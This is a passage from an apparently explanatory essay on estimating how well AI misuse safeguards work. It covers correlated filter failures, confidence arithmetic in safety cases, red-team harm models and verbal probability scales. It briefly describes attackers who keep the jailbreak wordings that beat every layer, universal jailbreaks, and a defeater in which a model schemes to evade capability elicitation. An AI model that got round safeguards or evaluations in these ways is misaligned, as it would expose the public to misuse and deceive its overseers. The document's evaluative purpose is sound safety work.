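Independence is a strong assumption. It means that an attempt that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second program. Without this assumption, the two percentages give only a range for the share of attempts that get past both safeguards, as two coverage figures do. That share is at most 28%, if the second program misses everything the filter misses, and at least 0%, if the two miss entirely different attempts. Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds.

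Where the total falls within this range determines whether the program is worth buying. If the program costs $100,000 a year and each misuse costs $10,000, the company breaks even when the total falls to 18. It would save a net $96,000 a year if the total fell to 8.4, but lose the full $100,000 if the total stayed at 28.

Considering the three routes separately can narrow the range. Suppose the company switches off both safeguards for vetted customers, and both stop disguised requests less often than direct ones. The last column below assumes the safeguards are independent within each route.

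| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Filter misses | Second program misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 60 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Disguised requests | 30 | 15 | 18 | 9 |
| Stolen accounts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All attempts | 100 | 28 | 30 | 19.1 |

The total is more than twice the 8.4 that simple multiplication gave, and the program is no longer worth running. If the program also misses every disguised request that the filter misses, the total rises to about 25.

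AI safeguards are likely to share weaknesses in this way, partly because developers may train several of them on the same examples. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses newly found jailbreaks to retrain both the chatbot and the programs that screen its requests and answers. This should fix known weaknesses in all of them, but a trick unlike any of the examples may then get past them all. Attackers who see only whether an answer arrives will also discard the wordings that any one layer blocks and reuse those that beat every layer, which makes joint failures more common. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, a recipe that turns any forbidden question into one that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. Once people share such a recipe, the safeguards' separate failure rates in earlier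 tests are a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

For the same reason, a safeguard with a poor score can be the better one to add. A login check that stopped only the ten attempts made through stolen accounts would miss 90% of attempts on its own. Added to the filter, it would leave 18 successes, fewer than the 19 that remain with the program that misses 30%.

The company can measure how much the failures overlap by running both safeguards on the same test attempts and counting how many beat both. It then doesn't need to assume that the safeguards fail independently, though real attackers may still differ from the testers.

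### Passing confidence up an argument

Anyone who assesses a whole safety case has to combine dozens of such judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby set out a method for this as the last stage of Assurance 2.0. It starts with the evidence, at the bottom of the argument.

For the chatbot, assessors can treat the measured claim, that the filter stopped 1,000 of 2,000 disguised requests, as certain. From that result, they have to estimate the probability that the useful claim about real attackers is true. They should first ask how likely the same result would be if that claim were false. If the testers were clumsy, the filter might have stopped as many requests whether or not the claim was true, and the test would then deserve little weight, however large it was. The assessors then multiply their estimate by their confidence in the side-claim.

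Bloomfield and Rushby treat later steps with a single supporting claim in much the same way. In their example, assessors are 80% confident in the supporting claim and 90% confident in the side-claim, and they multiply by 0.95 to allow for doubt about the inference itself. Their confidence in the conclusion is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%.

When several claims support a conclusion, the right way to combine their confidences depends on how the claims are related. The table shows the method's results for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

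| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, with any dependence | Subtract the total doubt from 100% | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later two, given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the concerns | Average them, with equal weights | 85% |
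| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion in an independent way | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The first figure is a lower bound. If all three claims are needed, the chance that all are true is between 55% and 80%, where 80% is the confidence in the weakest claim. If any one of them would be enough, the chance that at least one is true is between 90% and 100%. These are again Fréchet bounds, and they get wide when confidence is low. Two lines of support at 49% each give a 74% chance that at least one holds if they are independent, but without that assumption the chance could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

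In earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby used only the first two rules. They no longer recommend these rules for general use, because confidence falls at every level until the top claim has hardly any, largely regardless of the argument's content. The newer rules avoid this, but they give the assessor a choice that can change the result from 55% to 99.7% without any new evidence.

Averaging is the easiest rule to misuse. Suppose reviewers are 95%, 70% and 80% confident in the chatbot's figures for direct requests, disguised requests and stolen accounts, which averages to about 82%. The chatbot faces all three kinds of attempt every year, so all three figures need to be right. The chance of that is at most 70% and may be as low as 45%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest averaging for arguments divided by hazard, and it makes sense if only one of the situations can arise at a time, as when a car is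 either on a motorway or in a town.

The rule for independent support is odd too, because it can lower confidence when favourable evidence is added. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and a second piece of favourable evidence shouldn't make anyone less sure. If the two methods turned out to be nearly the same, the assessor would still have the testing result, so a floor of 95% would be more sensible here.

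### A cyber-misuse argument with numbers

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried the earlier version of the method on part of a published template. The template argues that an AI system lacks the ability to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. Since nobody can test for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, the researchers examined a fallback claim: if a new kind appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support this, each with its own side-claim:

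- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The paper assumes illustrative probabilities for all of these. With the side-claims taken into account, confidence in the three steps is 48%, 81% and 56%. A further side-claim, that the steps follow one another without delay, gets 80%. Multiplying all four gives about 17%. The more cautious rule adds up the doubts instead, which total more than 100%, so confidence is zero. The paper describes that rule as assuming independent claims, but it holds however the claims depend on one another, which is why it is so pessimistic.

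The researchers then calculated that, to be 95% confident in this fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven uncertain components. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future, such as that executives would shut down a profitable product. A full safety case has many more components, and 95% confidence may be far too low for a catastrophic risk.

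Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example with their new rules. Each step depends on the success of the one before, so multiplying the probabilities is exactly right, provided that the estimates for later steps assume the earlier ones worked. They report 22% because they leave out the side-claim about delays. The improved method still gives the argument a low probability, and it probably should, because the seven-day promise is a poor one if monitoring has only an even chance of detecting an attack in time.

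The paper also tested a way of getting estimates without human experts. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of all the answers and then revise their own. The researchers replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that is now well behind the best. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the answers were close enough.

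As a trial, the panel forecast 100 events from a public forecasting site that had been settled after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's own forecasts: its percentages more closely matched how often the events happened. The researchers then asked it how likely each of eight defeaters from the cyber template was to stand. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the worry that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, the possibility that a model schemes and evades the developer's attempts to draw out its abilities. These estimates were not used to produce the 17%, which was based on the assumed values.

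Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. The researchers count this consistency as a benefit, and it makes the procedure easy for an outsider to repeat. But it is weak evidence of accuracy, because the panel's 50 copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, even when they are given different job titles. Two filters trained on the same examples have the same problem. The researchers suggest mixing models with human experts.

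They also worry that monitoring, revision and shutdown may depend on the same staff and budget, so a single cut could weaken all three. Under the old rules, a more thorough argument also ends up with less confidence because it makes more claims. They treat the absolute figures with caution and consider them more useful for comparing versions of an argument.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

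The manager cannot get an estimate of harm from confidence in an argument. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer might produce one by paying a red team to attack its own system. Their example concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend weeks or months trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer measures how long the red team takes to get round the safeguards. For attackers who retry, this is a better measure than the share of single attempts that fail.

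Specialists first write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Each member of the red team tries to get the answers, and the developer records how many they have after each period of work. Bans would interrupt the exercise, so the developer instead adds time to a tester's score for every ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The resulting curve shows how long it takes to get a given number of answers.

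A second model turns that time into harm. For any version of the system, the expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how many people are willing to spend that long. In other words, it is attempts times damage times the average chance of success. Safeguards change only *p(t)*. If an unprotected chatbot would bring someone to a certain chance of success in 10 weeks, and getting round the safeguards takes another 20, that person now needs 30 weeks to reach the same chance.

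As an invented example, suppose there are 20 attempts a year, half lasting 10 weeks and half lasting 30, and each success does $1 billion of damage.

| Situation | Chance of success after 10 weeks | After 30 weeks | Successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.05 | $50 million |
| Chatbot without safeguards | 0.5% | 2% | 0.25 | $250 million |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.06 | $60 million |

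The unprotected chatbot adds $200 million of expected harm and the protected one adds $10 million, so the safeguards remove 95% of the added risk. The developer can compare the $10 million with a threshold it set in advance. Without an estimate of expected harm, the developer would have found a test result of "20 more weeks of work" hard to judge.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which makes all the safeguards useless at once. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because the attempts take so long. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time. A month would be far too slow for harms that someone could cause within a few days of getting the answers, and they leave that problem open. They also assume that a published jailbreak doesn't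 change how many people try. That seems optimistic, because news of one might attract people who otherwise wouldn't have tried.

The calculation rests on specialists' guesses about attempts, damage and willingness to spend time. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions of them. But an overly cautious evaluation that keeps "crying wolf" burdens companies for nothing. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That is persuasive here because the guesses would influence the decision anyway, and a critic can change them one at a time in the model.

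### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues built similar models for nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. They based the chance of success on the steps of the attack, which they took from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimated how it would change if attackers had a system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

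Nine security experts provided the second set of estimates for one of the models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models playing the role of experts provided the second set for the other models. To combine the estimates, a computer picked a random value for each factor from the range an expert considered plausible, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single total.

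The AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. No single factor explained most of the increase. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the human experts', but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities and were less uncertain, especially about more capable AI.

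Uncertainty grows quickly when people multiply estimates. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, the total could be wrong by a factor of about nine when the errors are independent, or 81 when one mistaken belief about attackers skews all four in the same direction. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They offer the models as a start and point out that nuclear power and aviation also moved from verbal to numerical assessment. Their models do not estimate how much particular safeguards help, but a developer could use the same four factors to do so. For example, an identity check might reduce the number of attackers, and a filter might reduce their chance of success.

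### When the arithmetic goes wrong

The most thorough criticism of numerical confidence is Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). The two NASA researchers examined twelve techniques. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then changed a few inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. For nine of the twelve, they found a case in which the answer was implausible.

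One technique calculates confidence that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The inventors were 90% confident that the engineers had done so and 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. The technique gave 89.5% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway left everything else alone and changed the confidence in the list:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
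|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

The last row can't be right, because someone who is almost certain that the engineers have overlooked hazards should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. All three results fit the formula 90% × (1 − 0.04 × the chance that the list is incomplete), so even certainty that the list is incomplete lowers the answer by only 3.6 percentage points. Graydon and Holloway kept the inventors' original inputs so that nobody could blame the result on their own choices. The inventors had called part of their probability table "very arbitrary", and a defender could say that better inputs would fix the problem, but an ordinary user would have had little besides the original inputs to go on.

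Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids this fault because it treats the completeness of the list as a side-claim and multiplies by its probability. The original example then gives 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%, and the extreme one gives 0.09%. They would also have rejected the extreme argument on logical grounds before calculating anything. The 0.09% means only that the argument gives almost no reason to think the system is safe, which seems right if nobody knows what the hazards are. It does not mean that the system is almost certainly dangerous.

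Other techniques let good evidence about some hazards hide bad evidence about another. One of them averages claim scores that range from −2 to 2. If nine hazards score 2 and a tenth scores −1, the average is 1.7, close to the maximum. If the engineers describe the first nine as a single hazard, the average drops to 0.5, although the system and the evidence are unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby's averaging rule has the same weakness when the weights are equal. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, and splitting the first into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because splitting the evidence ten ways would lower the confidence in each part. A simpler answer is to divide the old claim's weight among the ten new ones, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

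Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the techniques work in practice. One was supported by an experiment with 31 students, another by a survey of 21 safety experts, and the rest only by worked examples. They also warn of false precision. A manager may trust "89.5%" more than "fairly confident", even if both come from the same guess, so a numerical technique that is no better than a verbal one may be more dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the risk and give the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Engineers had serious worries about how its seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Safety practitioners also seem wary of numerical methods. In a study cited in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed viewed them negatively and one viewed them positively.

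### Using numbers that nobody fully trusts

An assessor can avoid false precision by giving a range. For the chatbot with its second program, that might be "between 8 and 28 successes a year, probably about 19". Whether this is precise enough depends on the decision. If the directors' limit is 30, every value in the range is acceptable and nobody needs a better estimate. If the limit is 20, the company has to test the two safeguards together before it can decide.

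Another remedy is sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example about software testing, using numbers they admit they "plucked from the air". In their model, an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing its tests. When they varied the inputs, they found that much of this chance came from the procedure that decides whether a test result counts as correct, which the original argument had assumed to be sound. Requiring a specification that is easier to test cut the chance to 13%. Although both figures are invented, the exercise led them to notice the unsupported assumption and add an argument for it.

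Such comparisons can hold even when the inputs are wrong. In the cyber-misuse fragment, the researchers asked which of two defeaters to investigate first. Removing the doubt about slow detection would raise confidence in that claim's evidence from 60% to 85%, and overall confidence from 17% to 25%. Removing the doubt about whether executives would follow the shutdown procedure would raise one input from 80% to 90%, and overall confidence only to 20%. Because the method multiplies its inputs, the first change raises overall confidence more, whatever the other five inputs are. A developer who believed none of the totals could still use this result to decide where to assign staff, after allowing for how much work each investigation would take.

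The decision to release a product is harder, because it depends on the total. Graydon and Holloway propose testing whether such totals can be trusted by collecting past safety cases and checking whether the systems with higher calculated confidence had fewer accidents. In most industries this would take a very long time, since accidents are rare and companies keep their safety cases confidential. A chatbot company that sees 100 attempts at misuse a year could start comparing its forecasts with its own records after twelve months, at least for ordinary kinds of misuse.

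## The case for words with agreed number ranges

Many assessors who accept that decisions need probabilities still hesitate to write one down. Dhami (2018) lists reasons why Canadian intelligence analysts were reluctant. They found it hard to calculate a figure for events they knew little about, worried that a number would look more precise than it was, and feared that someone would use the numbers to score them. The fear of being scored is an argument for numbers, since people learn little from forecasts that can't be scored. Any assessor who had tested a chatbot's filter on only 20 disguised requests would share the other two concerns.

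Words with agreed number ranges are a compromise between ordinary words and exact probabilities. The assessor writes "likely", and a published table fixes its meaning at, say, 55–80%. The sentence still reads like ordinary prose and implies no more precision than the range. Readers can use both ends of the range in calculations. They can also check the assessor's record. If only 40 of the 100 events that an assessor called "likely" happen, the assessor's judgement was poor, which would be hard to show if the word had no range.

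The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defends words on similar grounds. Most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too exact. The guidance adds that a fixed list stops writers from saying that something "might happen" without making clear whether they expect it.

### Kent and the poets

The idea of giving such words agreed number ranges goes back to a misunderstanding in 1951. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had joined the Central Intelligence Agency, helped to oversee an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds that meant. Kent put them at 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shook the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of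 the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he and his colleague Max Foster first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They soon saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. On the second attempt, they started from the numbers and kept five grades.

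| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but for which nobody could give odds. Writers were not to strengthen or weaken it with an adjective, which ruled out "serious possibility".

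Kent called the colleagues who resisted agreed number ranges "poets". One of them thought Kent's artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision, and wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for their flavour. R. Jack Smith, one of Kent's deputies, complained that Kent was turning the office into a bookie's shop. *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) reports that Kent replied he would rather be a bookie than a poet.

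The poets' best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. A more practical problem was that no one could tell the agency's director that a phrase he had just written on a draft was not on the list. Kent gave up on printing the table in every estimate. Habits also changed slowly. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted the words in the main judgements of US estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s and found that "will" was by far the most common, with over 700 uses. "Will" alone expresses no doubt, though some of those uses were presumably next to a word such as "probably".

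Kent also noticed that if something important has a 30% chance of happening, a writer who follows the table will call it "improbable", and readers will find that far more reassuring than the writer intended. This matters a great deal for safeguards. A manager who reads that thieves are "unlikely" to get past a login check might not guess that the assessor expects them to succeed nearly one time in three. Kent advised writers to add a few more words in such cases.

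### Three scales now in use

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, now gives them a common table in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the government's *IC Analytic Standards* page. Britain's analysts use a "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a scale that *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* sets out (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

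| ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
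| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

ICD 203 also has a second set of terms, from "remote" to "nearly certain", for the same ranges, and ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets.

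The American bands meet at their edges, so an 80% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst whose best estimate is 78% has to round it up or down. The IPCC's bands overlap because most of them run to 0% or 100%. Anything "very likely" is therefore also "likely", and "likely" means "at least 66%". This suits scientists who can rule out low probabilities but cannot say how high the true one is. It works less well for a dangerous event, because "unlikely" could mean a chance of 30% or of one in a million.

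The same probability can have a different label on each scale. A 42% chance of a breach is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. The British term has also changed its meaning. A 2010 slide by Omand in *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business* gave "realistic possibility" a range of 25–50%. That range included a 30% risk, which the British scale now labels "unlikely". Anyone who reads an old assessment therefore needs the table from the same period.

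AI researchers have considered borrowing one of these scales. Egg Syntax, who writes on the forum LessWrong, recommended the IPCC's terms in *AIS terminology proposal* (2024), partly because climate scientists have used them for decades in a bitter public controversy. A commenter suggested adding the number in brackets, as in "likely (75%)", and Egg Syntax agreed that this is often an improvement. Readers then don't need a table, and the writer's choice of scale matters little. Experiments on readers are needed to show whether such devices work.

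### Separating likelihood from confidence

For an important judgement, ODNI tells analysts to report both how likely the event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. It bars them from putting a "confidence level", such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood.

The chatbot shows why. Its directors will accept 30 successful misuses a year, and the forecast is 28. The actual total will vary with luck, so even if every rate in the forecast is right, the chance of staying within the limit is only about 78%. An assessor might report this badly:

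> We have moderate confidence that the filter is likely to keep misuse within the limit.

A reader may well treat "moderate confidence" as a second probability and mark down the first. Kent worried about the same thing with "we believe it likely". If both "believe" and "likely" mean 75%, multiplying them gives 56%, which is not what the writer meant. A better version uses two sentences:

> Misuse is likely (55–80%) to stay within the limit of 30 next year. We have low confidence in this judgement because we tested the filter on only 20 disguised requests.

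The second sentence shows how easily further testing could change the likelihood, which the likelihood alone cannot show. Suppose the filter stopped half of the disguised requests in its test. The chance of staying within the limit is about 78% if the test had 2,000 requests and about 70% if it had only 20. Both count as "likely". After the small test, though, further testing could show that the filter stops 60% of disguised requests, which would raise the chance to about 96%, or "almost certain". It could also show that the filter stops only 40%, which would lower the chance to about 44%, or "unlikely". A manager who reads "low confidence" can see that a larger test might be worth paying for before the release.

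IPCC authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts or studies as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five confidence levels from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these levels as probabilities. They want authors to state a likelihood for an event only when confidence is high, and authors can then leave the confidence unstated. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to admit ignorance. An assessor who has never tested a filter should say so, since "about even" would imply that the evidence on the two sides balances.

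Confidence and likelihood are hard to keep separate. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes that the IPCC has not updated its uncertainty framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear.

Britain's version may be the most useful for an AI safeguard. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. Volatility would often keep the confidence rating for an AI filter below "high" even after thorough testing, because attackers change their methods.

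### A trial of percentages in 1976

If readers need a table of numbers to understand the words, a report could print the numbers instead. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried this in January 1976, after senior Pentagon officials had complained for years about vague language. Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, wondered why analysts could not give percentages when weather forecasters did (Marchio 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*).

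Analysts put a percentage beside judgements in selected reports, and a letter from A to C to show their confidence in the sources. The agency then asked 750 readers of one series of reports what they thought. Only 128 replied, but most liked the percentages and said these increased their confidence in the agency's judgement. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency extended the percentages to all major judgements in that series and dropped the letters.

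The result slightly weakens the claim that readers prefer words. People who answer a survey may care more about precision than those who don't, and the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a study published the next year were generally content with "probably" and "likely". None of them mentioned the numerical experiments as something to copy. Writers seem to prefer words more strongly than readers do.

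Readers' lack of interest in the letters is some evidence against a separate confidence rating. But a "B" alone doesn't explain the rating, and readers might have found a sentence about the sources more useful.

The percentages continued until at least August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio could not establish exactly why they ended, but thinks the departure of the officials who had pushed for them was among the main causes. Some analysts had also worried that a percentage would make a hunch seem more precise than it was. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote such reports at the time, blamed inadequate training and a failure to track which judgements had proved right. Without those records, the agency lost much of the benefit of using numbers. The survey measured whether readers found the percentages useful, so it could not show whether the forecasts were accurate or whether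 readers made better decisions.

### Stating the size of an effect

A more basic limitation of likelihood scales is that they describe how probable an event is, whereas the manager wants to know how much a safeguard changes that probability. "The filter is likely to reduce misuse" could be true even if the filter stops only one attempt in a hundred.

Medicine has the closest existing vocabulary. Reviewers who summarise trials of a treatment often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating how certain the evidence is. It includes standard sentences with separate parts for the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence.

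| Certainty of the evidence | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large reduction | reduces | reduces slightly | results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | probably results in a large reduction | probably reduces | probably reduces slightly | probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | may result in a large reduction | may reduce | may reduce slightly | may result in little to no difference |

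When certainty is very low, reviewers write that the evidence is very uncertain. They lower the certainty for faults such as badly run trials, conflicting results, small samples, or patients who differ from the people the treatment is for. Similarly, the people who test an AI safeguard may differ from real attackers.

GRADE puts certainty and size in one sentence. This is less likely to confuse readers than combining likelihood and confidence, which ODNI's rule forbids, because "slightly" does not sound like a probability, whereas "likely" and "moderate confidence" both do. A reader could still mistake "probably reduces" for a statement that the treatment works on most patients. GRADE gives "probably" no number range, and Kent would have disliked its use of "may", which he allowed only when nobody could give odds.

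An AI company might adapt the sentences as follows, though no standards body has adopted this scheme. The size words depend on the share of otherwise successful attempts that the safeguard stops: "greatly reduces" for at least 90%, "reduces" for 50% to under 90%, "slightly reduces" for 10% to under 50%, and "makes little or no difference" for under 10%. A verb without a qualifier means records of real use agree with tests by skilled outsiders. "Probably" means only the outsiders' tests support the claim, and "may" means the evidence comes from small tests or from the company's own staff.

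Suppose the company has good records on direct requests but has tested only 20 disguised ones. Its report might read:

> The filter greatly reduces successful direct requests, from 60 a year to about 3, as long as the account-suspension rule stays in place. It may reduce successful disguised requests, from 30 a year to about 15, but the test was small and the true figure could be from 9 to 21. It makes no difference to the 10 attempts a year through stolen accounts, because it is switched off for those customers.

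This is far more informative than "partially addresses", and hardly longer than a typical entry in a risk register. Most of the improvement arguably comes from naming the routes and giving the numbers. The words help readers in a hurry, but their boundaries are arbitrary. For example, a filter that stopped 49% of disguised requests would only "slightly reduce" them. The words for two safeguards also can't be combined to describe their joint effect. Someone who adds a second safeguard that "probably reduces" misuse still has to find out whether it misses the same attempts as the first.

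### Telling 1% from 0.01%

The case for these scales is weakest for catastrophic risks. ICD 203's lowest band is 1–5%, so it has no term for a chance of 0.01%. The UK yardstick would call both 1% and 0.01% a "remote chance", and the IPCC would call both "exceptionally unlikely". Yet a catastrophe with a 1% chance each year has about a 39% chance of happening at least once in 50 years, while one with a 0.01% chance each year has about a 0.5% chance. A safeguard that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.01% would be very valuable, but an assessor could describe the risk in the same words before and after.

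The scales have this gap because they were designed for other problems. Few analysts could defend a distinction between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of a coup, and a 1983 US estimate of the Soviet space programme defined "very low" as less than 10%. Recent reports by AI developers also use "very low", often without a range. For rarer dangers, governments tend to switch to numbers. Britain's national risk assessment generally includes events with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). "Remote chance" (up to 5%) therefore covers a 5,000-fold range of probabilities among the risks the government plans for.

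One remedy is to add bands that shrink by a constant factor, as on the logarithmic scales used in shipping and safety engineering. An unsigned web page, also titled *Words of estimative probability*, reproduces an improvised scale from a 2014 risk assessment at Imperial College London. "Rare" runs from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a million, "very rare" down to 1 in a billion, and "ludicrously unlikely" down to 1 in a trillion. Even these bands are too wide here, because 0.9% and 0.01% are both "rare". Tenfold bands would separate them, but it takes five to get from 1% to the limit of 1 in 10 million a year that Buhl and colleagues used for frontier AI. English has too few distinct phrases for that many bands. The IPCC already uses both "extremely unlikely" (0–5%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%), and a reader without the table would have to guess which is rarer.

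Finer bands also make assessors more likely to claim more than they know. Even a 1% chance that a developer's safety argument is wrong can outweigh the tiny probability that the argument supports, and assessors then can't justify using the lowest bands.

Frequencies can distinguish more levels of risk than words can. "1 in 10,000 a year" is a hundred times rarer than "1 in 100 a year", as long as the writer gives the period and says what the figure applies to. If ten developers each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1 in 1,000. A regulator could not work that out from ten reports that each called the risk "remote". Egg Syntax concedes this too, suggesting in a post that actual numbers become more important as risks become more extreme.

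Comparisons can help readers grasp small probabilities. A 1% chance is slightly less likely than tossing six heads in a row, and a 0.01% chance is slightly less likely than tossing 13. Comparing the risk with a more familiar one, such as dying in a car crash, can mislead even if the arithmetic is right. Drivers choose to take that risk and get most of the benefit themselves, and crashes kill a few people at a time, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill thousands who had no say in the release. Such comparisons are safer for explaining how frequent an event is than for arguing that the risk is acceptable.

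## Do readers understand what the writer meant?

A table that defines "likely" as 55–80% helps only if readers apply it. Psychologists check this by showing people a sentence such as "a coup is likely", asking what probability the writer had in mind, and comparing the answers with the official range. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a test of this kind using sentences from a climate report. Later researchers have adapted the method to intelligence reports.

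### Putting the numbers beside the words

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of showing readers the ranges in ICD 203, the American scale. The 924 participants were members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", then gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of what the authors meant. One group saw only the words. Another could click on a link to the table of ranges, and a third could see a word's range by moving the mouse over it. The last group saw the range in brackets after the word.

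The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official range, as a share of their combined span. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 points of a 19-point span, so the overlap is 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
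| Words with a range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

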